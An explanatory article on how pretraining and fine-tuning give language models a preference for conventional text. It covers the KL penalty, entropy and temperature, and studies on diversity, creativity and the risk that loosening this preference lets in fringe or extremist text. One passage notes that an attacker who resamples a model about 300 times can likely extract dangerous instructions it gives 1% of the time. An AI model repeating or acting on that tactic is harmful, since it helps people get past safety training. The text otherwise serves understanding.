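# Exploration versus reliability in language model fine-tuning, and the risk of admitting fringe or harmful text

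## What is a language model's preference for conventional text?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely a piece of text is, given the text that comes before it. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on such models. Developers first pretrain a model, which means training it to predict a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. They then fine-tune it, training it further to answer questions, follow instructions and keep to safety rules.

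Both stages of training lead the model to give higher probability to wording and claims that were common in its training text, or that the people who rated its answers liked. This tendency is a prior toward conventional text, where "prior" is the statistical term for an expectation held before new evidence comes in. Here, "preference" is shorthand for this difference in probabilities and doesn't imply that the model has tastes or opinions.

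The prior, a language model's preference for conventional text, helps make chatbots reliable, meaning consistently accurate, coherent and within their safety rules. It also makes their stories resemble one another and can make them less likely to give a good but unusual answer. Developers therefore sometimes weaken it during fine-tuning to encourage exploration, in which the model produces outputs it would otherwise rarely produce, some of which may be better. But weakening the prior may also lead the model to produce conspiracy theories and extremist propaganda, since a well-behaved chatbot rarely produces those either.

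### How common text gets its probability

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After "The capital of France is", a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. "Paris" gets most of it, and words such as "a" and "located" share some of the rest. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

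$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the usual training rule, which is to adjust the model to minimise the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each next token in the training text. A phrase that occurs a million times counts a million times as much in that average as a phrase that occurs once. The best-scoring model therefore gives common continuations a high probability.

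A language model's preference for conventional text is often useful. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example from speech recognition, where "to recognize speech" and "to wreck a nice beach" sound nearly alike. A language model resolves the ambiguity by assigning the second phrase a much lower probability.

The rule does not take truth into account, though, so a model can assign more probability to a common mistake than to a rarely stated fact. Korbak (2024) notes in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that internet text contains many claims that are false, or true only in a limited context, and that models may imitate them.

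Language models favor probable text even in tasks where probability should make no difference. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested models on a cipher that shifts every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so each coded message has one correct solution. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a high-probability sentence and 13% when it was a low-probability one. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found the same pattern in OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable.

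Both models are old now, and the size of the gap may differ in current systems. The cipher tests establish a bias toward probable wording, and odd word sequences are very different from odd claims. It is reasonable to infer from the training rule that the bias extends to ideas, but there is less direct evidence for that.

### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. In Lambert's example, a pretrained model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue the pattern with "What is the capital of Germany?" After supervised fine-tuning, it answers that the capital of France is Paris.

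Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples. If the model writes ten jokes, for example, each one gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring jokes more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people will choose. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had people pick the best of four continuations of a passage. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to train a model to write vividly descriptive continuations, which people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

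Maximising reward alone is a poor way to fine-tune a language model. Korbak shows that a model that did this optimally would produce its single highest-scoring text every time, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Ziegler and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem. As they let the model move further from its starting point, its reward rose and its text became less natural.

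So developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this training, called the reference model, and charge for departures from it. The copy is often the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The charge is the KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

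$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 1% and training has raised it to 10%. Each time the model writes that sentence, the penalty comes to $\beta \ln 10$, or about 2.3β. With β at 0.1, that is 0.23 units of reward; with β at 0.01, it is a tenth of that.

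Lambert points out that this form of the divergence is asymmetric. It grows large when the new model puts substantial probability on text that the reference model considers very unlikely. The penalty therefore most strongly discourages text that the reference model would rarely write, regardless of the text's merits.

Human raters also tend to favour familiar text, other things being equal. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias. *Verbalized Sampling*, their paper, tests for it using HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate scores for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores, the more typical answer, as measured by its probability under a pretrained model, tended to have the higher helpfulness score.

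The same paper works out what this bias does to an ideally trained model. If α is the weight that raters give to typicality, and $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the part of the reward that reflects real quality, then

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose two jokes are equally good, but one is twice as probable as the other under the reference model. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and the more probable joke becomes four times as probable as the other. If γ is high enough, only the more probable joke remains. In the paper's illustration, five requests for a joke about coffee all return the same one, about the coffee that got mugged.

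Raters may not fully explain a model's preference for conventional text. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two openly released model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training stages and collected 1,389 very short stories. They measured how surprising each story was, token by token, to a pretrained model from the other family. Stories from Zephyr's fine-tuned models were 24 to 25% less surprising than those from their pretrained base model, and for OLMo-2 the drop was 7 to 9%. Almost all of the decrease occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on ranked preferences.

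The evidence comes from small models and ten story prompts, but the order of events counts against the explanation that ratings alone are responsible. That explanation is still possible because, according to Lambert, the training recipe OLMo-2 follows takes its example answers mainly from other companies' finished models, and those answers could reflect the tastes of those companies' raters.

### Three ways to loosen the preference

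Exploratory fine-tuning is further training that weakens a language model's preference for conventional text. Developers can do this in three quite different ways, and a finding about one may not apply to the others.

They can let the model move further from the reference model, usually by lowering β. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) reduces the penalty only where the pretrained model is unsure of the next token, which worked better than the ordinary penalty on addition problems. But the reward still determines the direction in which the model moves. If the reward comes from raters who prefer familiar text, lowering β raises γ in the formula above, which makes the output *more* conventional among equally good answers.

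Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. A model that gives four words 25% each has an entropy of 1.39 nats (units based on natural logarithms), while one that gives a single word 97% and the other three 1% each has an entropy of 0.17 nats. Some training methods reward entropy directly, which encourages the model to spread its probability more widely. Korbak shows that the KL penalty already includes such a reward, because part of it favours text to which the model in training currently assigns low probability. This is another reason weakening the penalty need not make outputs more varied.

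Sampling temperature has a similar effect when the model generates text, without further training. Sampling divides the model's raw scores by the temperature, $T$, before converting them into probabilities. If two candidate words have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 2 changes these to 67% and 33%, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%. The more likely word remains more likely in both cases. Raising the temperature shifts probability toward less likely words regardless of their quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that responses become random and unhelpful when entropy is too high, and repetitive when it is too low.

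Finally, developers can train the model on unconventional text or reward it for producing such text. A model fine-tuned on surrealist poems will tend to write surrealist poems. This training need not make the model's outputs more varied. A model fine-tuned on flat-earth essays could have very low entropy and argue for a flat earth every time.

These changes affect the coffee joke differently. Lowering β changes little until another joke scores higher. Increasing entropy or temperature makes all the other jokes more likely, along with some sentences that aren't jokes. Fine-tuning on a book of absurdist humour replaces the mugging with the kind of humour in that book.

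### Conventional, true and harmless

A model's probabilities reflect how conventional a claim is, which is different from whether the claim is true or harmful.

In 1912 the German scientist Alfred Wegener argued that the continents had drifted apart. He was right that they move, but most geologists dismissed the idea for about half a century. For much of the twentieth century, the textbook view was that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. This was wrong, and in the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren traced most ulcers to a bacterium. Nearly all scholars reject the claim that the Earl of Oxford wrote Shakespeare's plays, but the claim hurts nobody.

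Conventional text can also be harmful. For example, biology textbooks in the early twentieth century commonly taught eugenics. Even true statements can be dangerous, such as a correct recipe for a nerve agent.

A language model's preference for conventional text can give a sound but unpopular hypothesis the same low probability as a vicious slander. Changing the temperature or the KL penalty then affects both in the same way. To treat them differently, developers need something that depends on content, such as a reward, a filter or a choice of training text.

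### Fringe, conspiratorial and extremist text

Fringe text is text whose claims lie far outside accepted evidence or opinion. It may be harmless or harmful, and it is occasionally right. People disagree about what counts as fringe, partly because "accepted" doesn't specify by whom or when. Wegener's theory of continental drift was fringe in 1920 and is now taught in schools. Evidence and opinion can also conflict at the same point in time. The Warren Commission, the official inquiry into President Kennedy's assassination, found no evidence of a conspiracy, yet for decades majorities of Americans have doubted that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone. That doubt is fringe by the standard of the commission's findings but conventional according to opinion polls. The internet text used to train a model will include plenty of both views.

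Conspiratorial text attributes important events to a secret, powerful group with malicious aims, often contradicting the mainstream account. Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) use a similar description in *CONSPIRED* but acknowledge that no definition is universally accepted. They rely more on the style of reasoning, which they break down using a framework that cognitive scientists designed for teachers and fact-checkers. Features of conspiratorial reasoning include extreme suspicion of official accounts, a readiness to hold contradictory beliefs, a self-image as both victim and hero, and a habit of treating counter-evidence as further proof of the plot.

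A text can show all of these marks and still be correct. Bates and colleagues cite Watergate and the surveillance programmes of the US National Security Agency as conspiracy theories that later proved accurate. A detector of conspiratorial style therefore can't be relied on to identify false text, and a fact-checker will miss some conspiratorial text whose individual claims are accurate.

Extremist text promotes violence against a group or dehumanises it. Whether text is extremist depends on what it promotes, not on its accuracy or style of argument. A conspiracy theory can also be extremist if it casts an ethnic or religious group as the plotters and calls for action against them. Many conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA staged the moon landings, do neither.

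Developers have serious reasons to loosen a model's prior. *PRISM* (2026) describes models whose outputs have narrowed to a few familiar kinds. Repeated samples from these models are similar, which makes rare but stronger answers harder to find. A wider search could find those answers, but it could also find rare answers that are false or vicious. This raises the question of whether developers can get a model to produce unusual good ideas without the bad ones.

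## What does a model gain from wider exploration, and what does it lose in reliability?

A wider search helps when good answers are rare and someone can recognise them. Suppose a model gives a useful but unusual answer 2% of the time. A single request will probably miss it, but the chance of getting it at least once in a hundred independent requests is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. If fine-tuning has reduced the answer's frequency to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 10%.

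A mathematician with a proof checker can easily discard a model's failed attempts, but a patient who asks one question and reads one reply can't. The quality of the model's usual answer therefore matters much more to the patient than an occasional, surprisingly good one.

### Ten answers from two models

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much variety a model loses in fine-tuning and how much quality it gains. They compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta released openly: the base model, which was only pretrained, and the aligned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also fine-tuned to follow instructions and behave as people want.

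Wang and colleagues gave both models open-ended requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and drew ten answers to each request. They measured diversity by grouping answers that meant the same thing and counting the groups. They measured quality by averaging the scores that a separate reward model gave the answers.

| Model | Distinct meanings in ten answers | Average reward |
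|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (aligned) | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model was 3.15 times as diverse, and the aligned model's quality score was 5.95 times as high.

Both ratios can be misleading. The zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary, so a score six times as high doesn't mean the answers are six times as good. And if raters favour familiar text, as Zhang and colleagues found, the reward model may score some answers lower just for being unusual. The diversity count, by contrast, errs in favour of base models, because they often ignore the request and an answer that does so counts as a new meaning.

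The averages also don't determine which model offers a user more usable answers. If every distinct answer from the aligned model is usable, the base model offers at least as many only if at least 32% of its distinct answers are usable.

Wang and colleagues then combined the two models in a method called BACo. Earlier work had found that a base model and its aligned version agree on most next tokens, so the two can take turns within a sentence. A small program called a router chooses which model supplies each token. Under one rule, it chooses the base model whenever that model's most likely token has a probability below a set threshold, because several continuations are then plausible.

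For example, after "This summer you should visit", the base model might give its top destination a probability of 8%. That is below a threshold of 30%, so the base model would choose the destination. After "the Grand", it might give "Canyon" 95%, so the aligned model would write that word. Other rules give punctuation and function words such as "and" to the aligned model, which keeps the text tidy. Raising the threshold lets the base model write more of the answer.

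Wang and colleagues tested BACo on instruction following, dialogue and story writing. Its best router improved diversity and quality jointly by 21.3% over the strongest competing method that needs no further training, and human evaluations supported the result. Much of the usual loss in quality therefore seems to come from loosening the model at every word, even where only one continuation makes sense. The selective penalty in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* rests on a similar idea.

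But a model can also be unsure where a fringe or harmful continuation is possible. Many continuations of "The real cause of the war was" are plausible, and BACo would take one from the base model, which has had no safety training. The 13 measures in the evaluation cover diversity and quality, so the 21.3% improvement doesn't show how often BACo produces fringe text.

### A million poems

Llama-3-8B dates from 2024, and ten answers are a small sample. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, looked for repetition on a much larger scale, using about 1.13 million poems written by sixteen openly released models. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had models word the requests in many ways, so that no single phrasing would shape the results.

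Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66%. Mistral's Ministral 3 models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Some patterns were specific to one model family. "Plea" appeared in 26 to 53% of poems by Google's Gemma 3 models, depending on model size, and in no more than 2% of any other model's.

The models' rhymes were also repetitive. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31 to 50% of all the rhymes a model used, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 published human poems. Part of that gap probably comes from the size of the collections. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, and a larger collection includes more rare rhymes, which increases the number of pairs in the top 1%.

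The models can use a wider range of rhymes than they usually do. Even the one with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words. If a model can already rhyme these words but seldom does, a developer can increase variety by making them more probable, without teaching the model anything new.

Some of the rare words are mistakes, however. GPT-OSS produced "dimened", apparently for "dimmed", and Alibaba's Qwen3 models wrote "unrelentless" in 20 poems. An OLMo model wrote "unwavsystem"; it seems to have put the token "system" where the apostrophe in "unwav'ring" belonged. Raising the temperature makes "dimened" more likely along with the neglected rhymes.

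All sixteen models had already been through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. The poems therefore show how repetitive the finished models are, but not which stage of training made them repetitive.

### Is unusual wording creative?

If developers reward unusual text, they need a way to measure how unusual it is. A common measure is n-gram novelty, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Text scores high if its n-grams are rare or absent in a very large body of text.

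In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) checked this measure against the judgment of 26 professional writers. The writers read 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 passages that OLMo models had written from summaries of that fiction. They judged whether each highlighted expression made sense on its own, fitted its context and seemed original. An expression counted as creative only if it passed all three tests.

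The writers made 8,618 such judgments. They found about 9% of the most novel quarter of expressions creative. That figure should be compared with a baseline, because creative expressions are rare at any level of novelty. The writers rated an expression original in only 7% of all their judgments.

More novel expressions were more likely to be rated creative. Each additional standard deviation of n-gram novelty multiplied the odds of a creative rating by 1.96, which would raise a 5% chance to about 9%. But about a quarter of the creative expressions were less novel than average. One, from a human author, was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses only ordinary words.

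Expressions from the OLMo models were less likely to fit their context when they were more novel. For OLMo-2, each standard deviation increase in novelty lowered the odds of a fit by about 38%, and the drop was smaller for the older OLMo. In the passages by *New Yorker* authors, novelty made no detectable difference to fit.

Saakyan and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, leading models in 2025. GPT-5 wrote of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a phrase that was highly novel but, in the writers' view, didn't fit. The overall trend for these models was in the same direction as for OLMo, but with five passages from each, it could easily be chance.

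A reward for n-gram novelty alone would therefore reinforce about ten uncreative expressions for every creative one. It would also encourage incoherent text unless it included a separate check that expressions fit their context.

### Training on a word game

None of these experiments changed a model's training to encourage exploration. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues came closer in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026). They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), to play a simplified version of the board game Codenames.

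In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue that should lead teammates to certain words on the board and away from the others. "Platform", for example, could link "chair", "altar" and "stage". A good clue needs an unusual association that other players can still follow, so the game rewards both exploration and accuracy.

For each clue, a separate model guessed the words. With $T$ as the target words, $N$ as the other words on the board and $G$ as the guesses, the reward was

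$$\frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|}-\frac{|N\cap G|}{|N|}-\frac{|G\setminus(T\cup N)|}{|G|}$$

Suppose the board has three target words and two others. If a clue leads to two targets and one wrong word, it earns 2/3 − 1/2, or about 0.17. The last term penalises guesses that aren't on the board. Deshpande and colleagues removed the KL penalty entirely.

The 8-billion-parameter model improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, mostly by small amounts. Its score for long stories rose from 48.2 to 48.8 out of 100. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 80% to 67%.

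The competition has only 30 problems, so the model went from solving 24 to solving 20. On the 2025 competition its score didn't change, and on graduate-level science questions it fell by two percentage points. Together, these results are weak evidence for a general loss of precision.

The results on Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle, suggest how such a loss might arise. Players sort 16 words into four groups of four, and each word belongs to only one group. The puzzle resembles Codenames, but the trained model solved 47% of puzzles perfectly, compared with 51% for the original model. In the reasoning traces that Deshpande and colleagues inspected, the trained model broke the one-group rule 17 times and the original model broke it 7 times. The difference disappeared when they turned off the model's long reasoning. They suggest that their simplified game may have had too few rules to teach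 the model to respect constraints.

The two smaller models moved in the opposite direction. The smallest solved 17 problems on AIME 2024, up from 13, but its word choices became less varied. Deshpande and colleagues asked it a hundred times for ten unrelated words, and the share of distinct words in the combined lists fell from 20% to 10%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 16% to 11%.

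Two of the three models showed less variety by this measure after training without the KL penalty. But reinforcement learning often reduces entropy anyway, and none of the three runs used the penalty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of removing it from the effect of the game. Deshpande and colleagues advise against using their models where factual accuracy is critical, such as for medical advice.

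### Novel answers from instruction-tuned models

Fine-tuning does not always bring a model closer to its pretraining text. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of very small models whose pretraining text is public. For each output, they searched that text for the passage closest in meaning, then compared how close the match was with the matches found for human writing on similar material. To avoid counting nonsense as novel, they kept only correct answers to mathematics and factual questions, and only rewritten passages that overlapped enough with a reference version.

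Davydov and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned models produced answers further from the pretraining text than the base models did, most clearly in SmolLM2. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding, because they measured variety across repeated answers rather than distance from the training text. A model that produced the same new joke every time would score high on distance and as low as possible on variety.

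The increase in distance also has other explanations. The search covered the pretraining text but not the fine-tuning examples, so an answer that closely followed one of those examples could look novel. The comparison also covered different sets of answers. On school mathematics problems, the larger SmolLM2 model contributed 394 correct answers before instruction tuning and 649 after it.

Some of the measured novelty may also be error that the filter missed, as one of the paper's examples suggests. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model answered that it is harmless, while the instruction-tuned model warned that it can block the digestive system. The warning was much further from the pretraining text. Davydov and colleagues count both answers as correct, but the warning fits poorly with the reference answer, which is that gum passes through the digestive system.

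### Breadth and validity in theory

Theorists have asked whether variety and correctness must conflict. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) reduced the question to a game. A "language" in this game is any infinite set of strings, which can be thought of as all the acceptable outputs. An adversary secretly chooses a language from a known, possibly infinite list and reveals its strings one by one. The strings can come in any order, but each must eventually appear.

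After each example, an algorithm has to produce a new string, and it is never told whether its outputs are correct. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, every string it produces belongs to the language and hasn't yet appeared.

Earlier work by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed that no algorithm can reliably identify the secret language in this game unless the list of candidate languages is quite restricted. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can always learn to generate text from the secret language, provided the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The tradeoff is that the algorithm may end up using only a narrow part of the language.

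This example simplifies one from Kleinberg and Mullainathan. Suppose the list contains the set of all integers and the sets "every integer from 0 up", "every integer from −1 up", "every integer from −2 up" and so on. The adversary has revealed 4, 0, 9 and −2.

An algorithm can always answer with the largest number so far plus one, which here is 10. Every set on the list contains 10, so the answer is valid whichever set the adversary chose. The algorithm can continue forever without a mistake, but it will never produce a negative number.

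Now suppose the algorithm must also achieve breadth, meaning that it can eventually produce every valid number. It must decide whether to include −3, which is invalid if the secret set starts at −2 but required if the set contains all integers. Waiting for more numbers doesn't help, because the adversary can keep revealing numbers from −2 up until the algorithm rules out −3, then reveal −3 and do the same with −4. By repeating this, the adversary can reveal every integer while the algorithm keeps ruling out valid numbers.

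The general algorithm narrows its range in a similar way. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that the algorithm keeps a chain of candidate languages, each contained in the one before and each containing all the examples so far. It draws its output from a language far along the chain. Once there are enough examples, the chain includes the true language and every later language is a subset of it, so the output is valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the early stage, when the algorithm draws from sets that are too large, to hallucination, in which a model produces plausible falsehoods. They compare the later narrowing to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few kinds of output.

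*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether this trade-off was necessary. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) answered this for a version of the game with randomly drawn examples. For most lists of languages, no generator in a large class, which includes models that predict the next token, can be both valid and broad, however many examples it sees.

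The barrier disappears if the algorithm also receives negative examples, which are strings labelled as outside the language. In the number game, the algorithm could assume that all integers are valid until it learned otherwise. If it had seen −2 and then learned that −3 was invalid, it would know the exact set. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback during fine-tuning can provide this information, since a rejected answer is a kind of negative example.

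The theorem doesn't determine how well real models can combine variety with accuracy, because it counts a generator as invalid if it has any chance of producing a wrong string. Ordinary language models give every token some probability, so they fail this test unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely tokens. The theorem doesn't distinguish between errors that occur once in ten answers and once in a billion, but users care about that difference.

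"Valid" also has a special meaning here. All the examples come from the true language, so anything in the training text is valid by definition. Kalavasis and colleagues say that a model repeating "The Earth is flat" because of errors in its training data is not hallucinating in their sense. A generator with perfect breadth would have to be able to produce every conspiracy theory in its training text. Much fringe text is already in the training data, so a theorem about inventing invalid text does not cover it.

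### Safety and minority views

Researchers disagree about how much convergence is desirable. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues that the value of variation depends on a task's purpose. Variation is useful in creative writing, but in answers to factual questions it usually means that some answers are wrong. In safety, the goal is for a model to keep to its rules however someone phrases a request.

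The case for convergence is strong in safety because repeated sampling also helps attackers, who need only one failure. If a model gives dangerous instructions in 1% of its answers, someone who asks 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting them.

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that AI safety should treat loss of diversity as a harm in itself. Minority groups appear less often in training text, and models that favour the most common patterns make them rarer still. Fine-tuning then pushes the model toward what developers consider safe and desirable, which can narrow its output in ways they didn't intend. Rios-Sialer also points out that giving up diversity doesn't guarantee safety.

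Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, for a love story about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening identified the nurse as male, same-sex relationships became more common. In some stories that began with a nurse "and his partner," the model later described the nurse as a woman. This example illustrates the concern, but it covers only one prompt and one model, so it doesn't show how widespread the problem is. It also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

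Safety and diversity don't conflict in this example, since no safety rule requires nurses to be women. Raising the temperature isn't an obvious remedy either, because Rios-Sialer cites research finding that it adds more incoherence than novelty.

Dhingra considers a harder case, in which someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The model should give the same safe dosage limits every time, but it should also offer a range of treatments. This works well when experts agree on which treatments belong in the range, but when they disagree, a rule that excludes quack cures may also exclude a minority view worth considering.

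In the early 1980s, a model that always followed the textbooks on stomach ulcers would have left out the bacterium that Marshall and Warren were investigating as a possible cause. A better answer would have given the standard view, mentioned the new hypothesis and explained how much evidence each had.

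## How much rare text does a looser preference let in?

To get a model to mention the ulcer bacterium more often, developers have to make a rare answer more probable. Other rare answers can become more probable too, and the training objective determines how much each one gains.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone in 1983 asks a model what causes stomach ulcers. The reference model assigns a probability of 0.989 to the conventional answer, stress and excess acid. It assigns 0.010 to an unusual but sound answer, a bacterium, and the remaining 0.001 to a fringe answer, that drug companies secretly poison people to sell them antacids.

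### From the objective to the best policy

Besides the reward for entropy that Korbak identified, the ordinary KL penalty contains a reward for text that is probable under the reference model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, gave each of these rewards its own weight. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\right]+\alpha H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right]$$

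As before, $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. Researchers call the full set of probabilities that a model gives to answers a policy. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ means the average over answers $y$ that the model in training writes, and $H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$ is its entropy. The weight α sets how strongly training rewards entropy, and β now sets only how strongly it rewards staying close to the reference model. (This α has nothing to do with the typicality weight in Zhang and colleagues' formula.)

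If α and β are equal, the last two terms combine into the ordinary penalty:

$$\beta H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

To find the best policy, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another. At the best policy, no such move can raise the total, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every answer. Differentiating the objective gives that worth, which has to equal some constant $c$:

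$$r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)-\alpha\log\pi(y)-\alpha=c$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^{*}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the ordinary penalty, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) notes that this is the only optimum.

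Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$ and leaves the odds between them:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1)}{\pi^{*}(y_2)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\alpha}\right)$$

The odds between the bacterium and the poisoning plot depend only on how probable each was to begin with and on the difference between their rewards. Whether either claim is true affects the odds only if it changes the reward.

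### Flattening the probabilities

Suppose first that all three answers earn the same reward and α is twice β, so that β/α is 0.5. The formula takes the square root of each reference probability, which gives about 0.994, 0.100 and 0.032. Dividing each by their sum, 1.126, gives 0.883, 0.089 and 0.028.

The bacterium is now about 9 times as probable as before, and the poisoning plot is 28 times as probable. The bacterium was 10 times as probable as the plot under the reference model, but is only about 3 times as probable under the flattened model. With these settings, flattening multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to one over the square root of its original probability, so the factor is ten times as large for an answer that was a hundred times rarer.

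The example may understate the problem, because real answers come in many wordings. Suppose the fringe answer's 0.001 is split among a thousand conspiracy theories, each with a probability of one in a million, while the other two answers have one wording each. The square root of each theory's probability is 0.001, so the theories' combined weight is 1.0, slightly more than the conventional answer's, and the fringe share would rise to 48%. But the conventional answer has many wordings too, and if all three answers had equally many, the fringe share would return to 2.8%. The share depends on how many forms each kind of text takes, and nonsense takes more forms than any other kind.

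Slocum and colleagues tested separate weights on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of answers that people had ranked. DPO needs no separate reward model but has the same ideal solution as training with the ordinary KL penalty. They kept β at 0.1 and raised α from 0.1 to 1.1. For comparison, they raised the sampling temperature of a model with equal weights.

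They then drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and scored them on three measures of diversity and three of quality. Raising α gave a better tradeoff than raising the temperature in all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure, and a better tradeoff than sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens in six of the nine. Quality eventually fell as α rose, but the answers never became mostly nonsense.

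Some two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative show the difference. With equal weights, the doctor in both sample stories was called Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, one story broke down into fragments of computer code. With α twice β, the two stories had different doctors and stayed readable.

Temperature does more damage because it flattens the probabilities for each token separately. If a higher temperature adds a 1% chance of a junk token at each step, about 63% of 100-token answers will contain at least one. The formula instead flattens the probabilities of whole answers without changing their order.

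More variety also helped with hard problems. On the hardest school mathematics questions, the model with a larger α outperformed the equal-weight model by 10% when each had 128 attempts per question, and it matched the equal-weight model's 128-attempt result in 84. Equal weights worked best on easy and medium questions.

Slocum and colleagues see separate weights partly as a way to represent minority views. Suppose two answers are equally probable under the reference model and 80% of raters prefer the first. With α and β both at 0.1, the ideal model gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time. Raising α to 1 lowers that share to 80%, which matches the raters.

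But this applies to any minority preference. If 2% of raters prefer a conspiracy theory, the same change would take it from practically never to one answer in fifty. Some of those raters may have clicked the wrong button. In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for the diversity tests, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that may be random error. The researchers suggest this is one reason intermediate values of α worked best. Their scores for diversity, quality, mathematics and calibration would not distinguish a fresh idea from a fringe one, so the experiments don't show how much fringe text a larger α admits in practice.

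### Rewarding the unusual answers

If the developers reward originality under the ordinary penalty, with α and β both at 0.1, both unusual answers get a reward of 1 and the conventional answer gets 0. Dividing 1 by 0.1 gives an exponent of 10, so each unusual answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, before rescaling.

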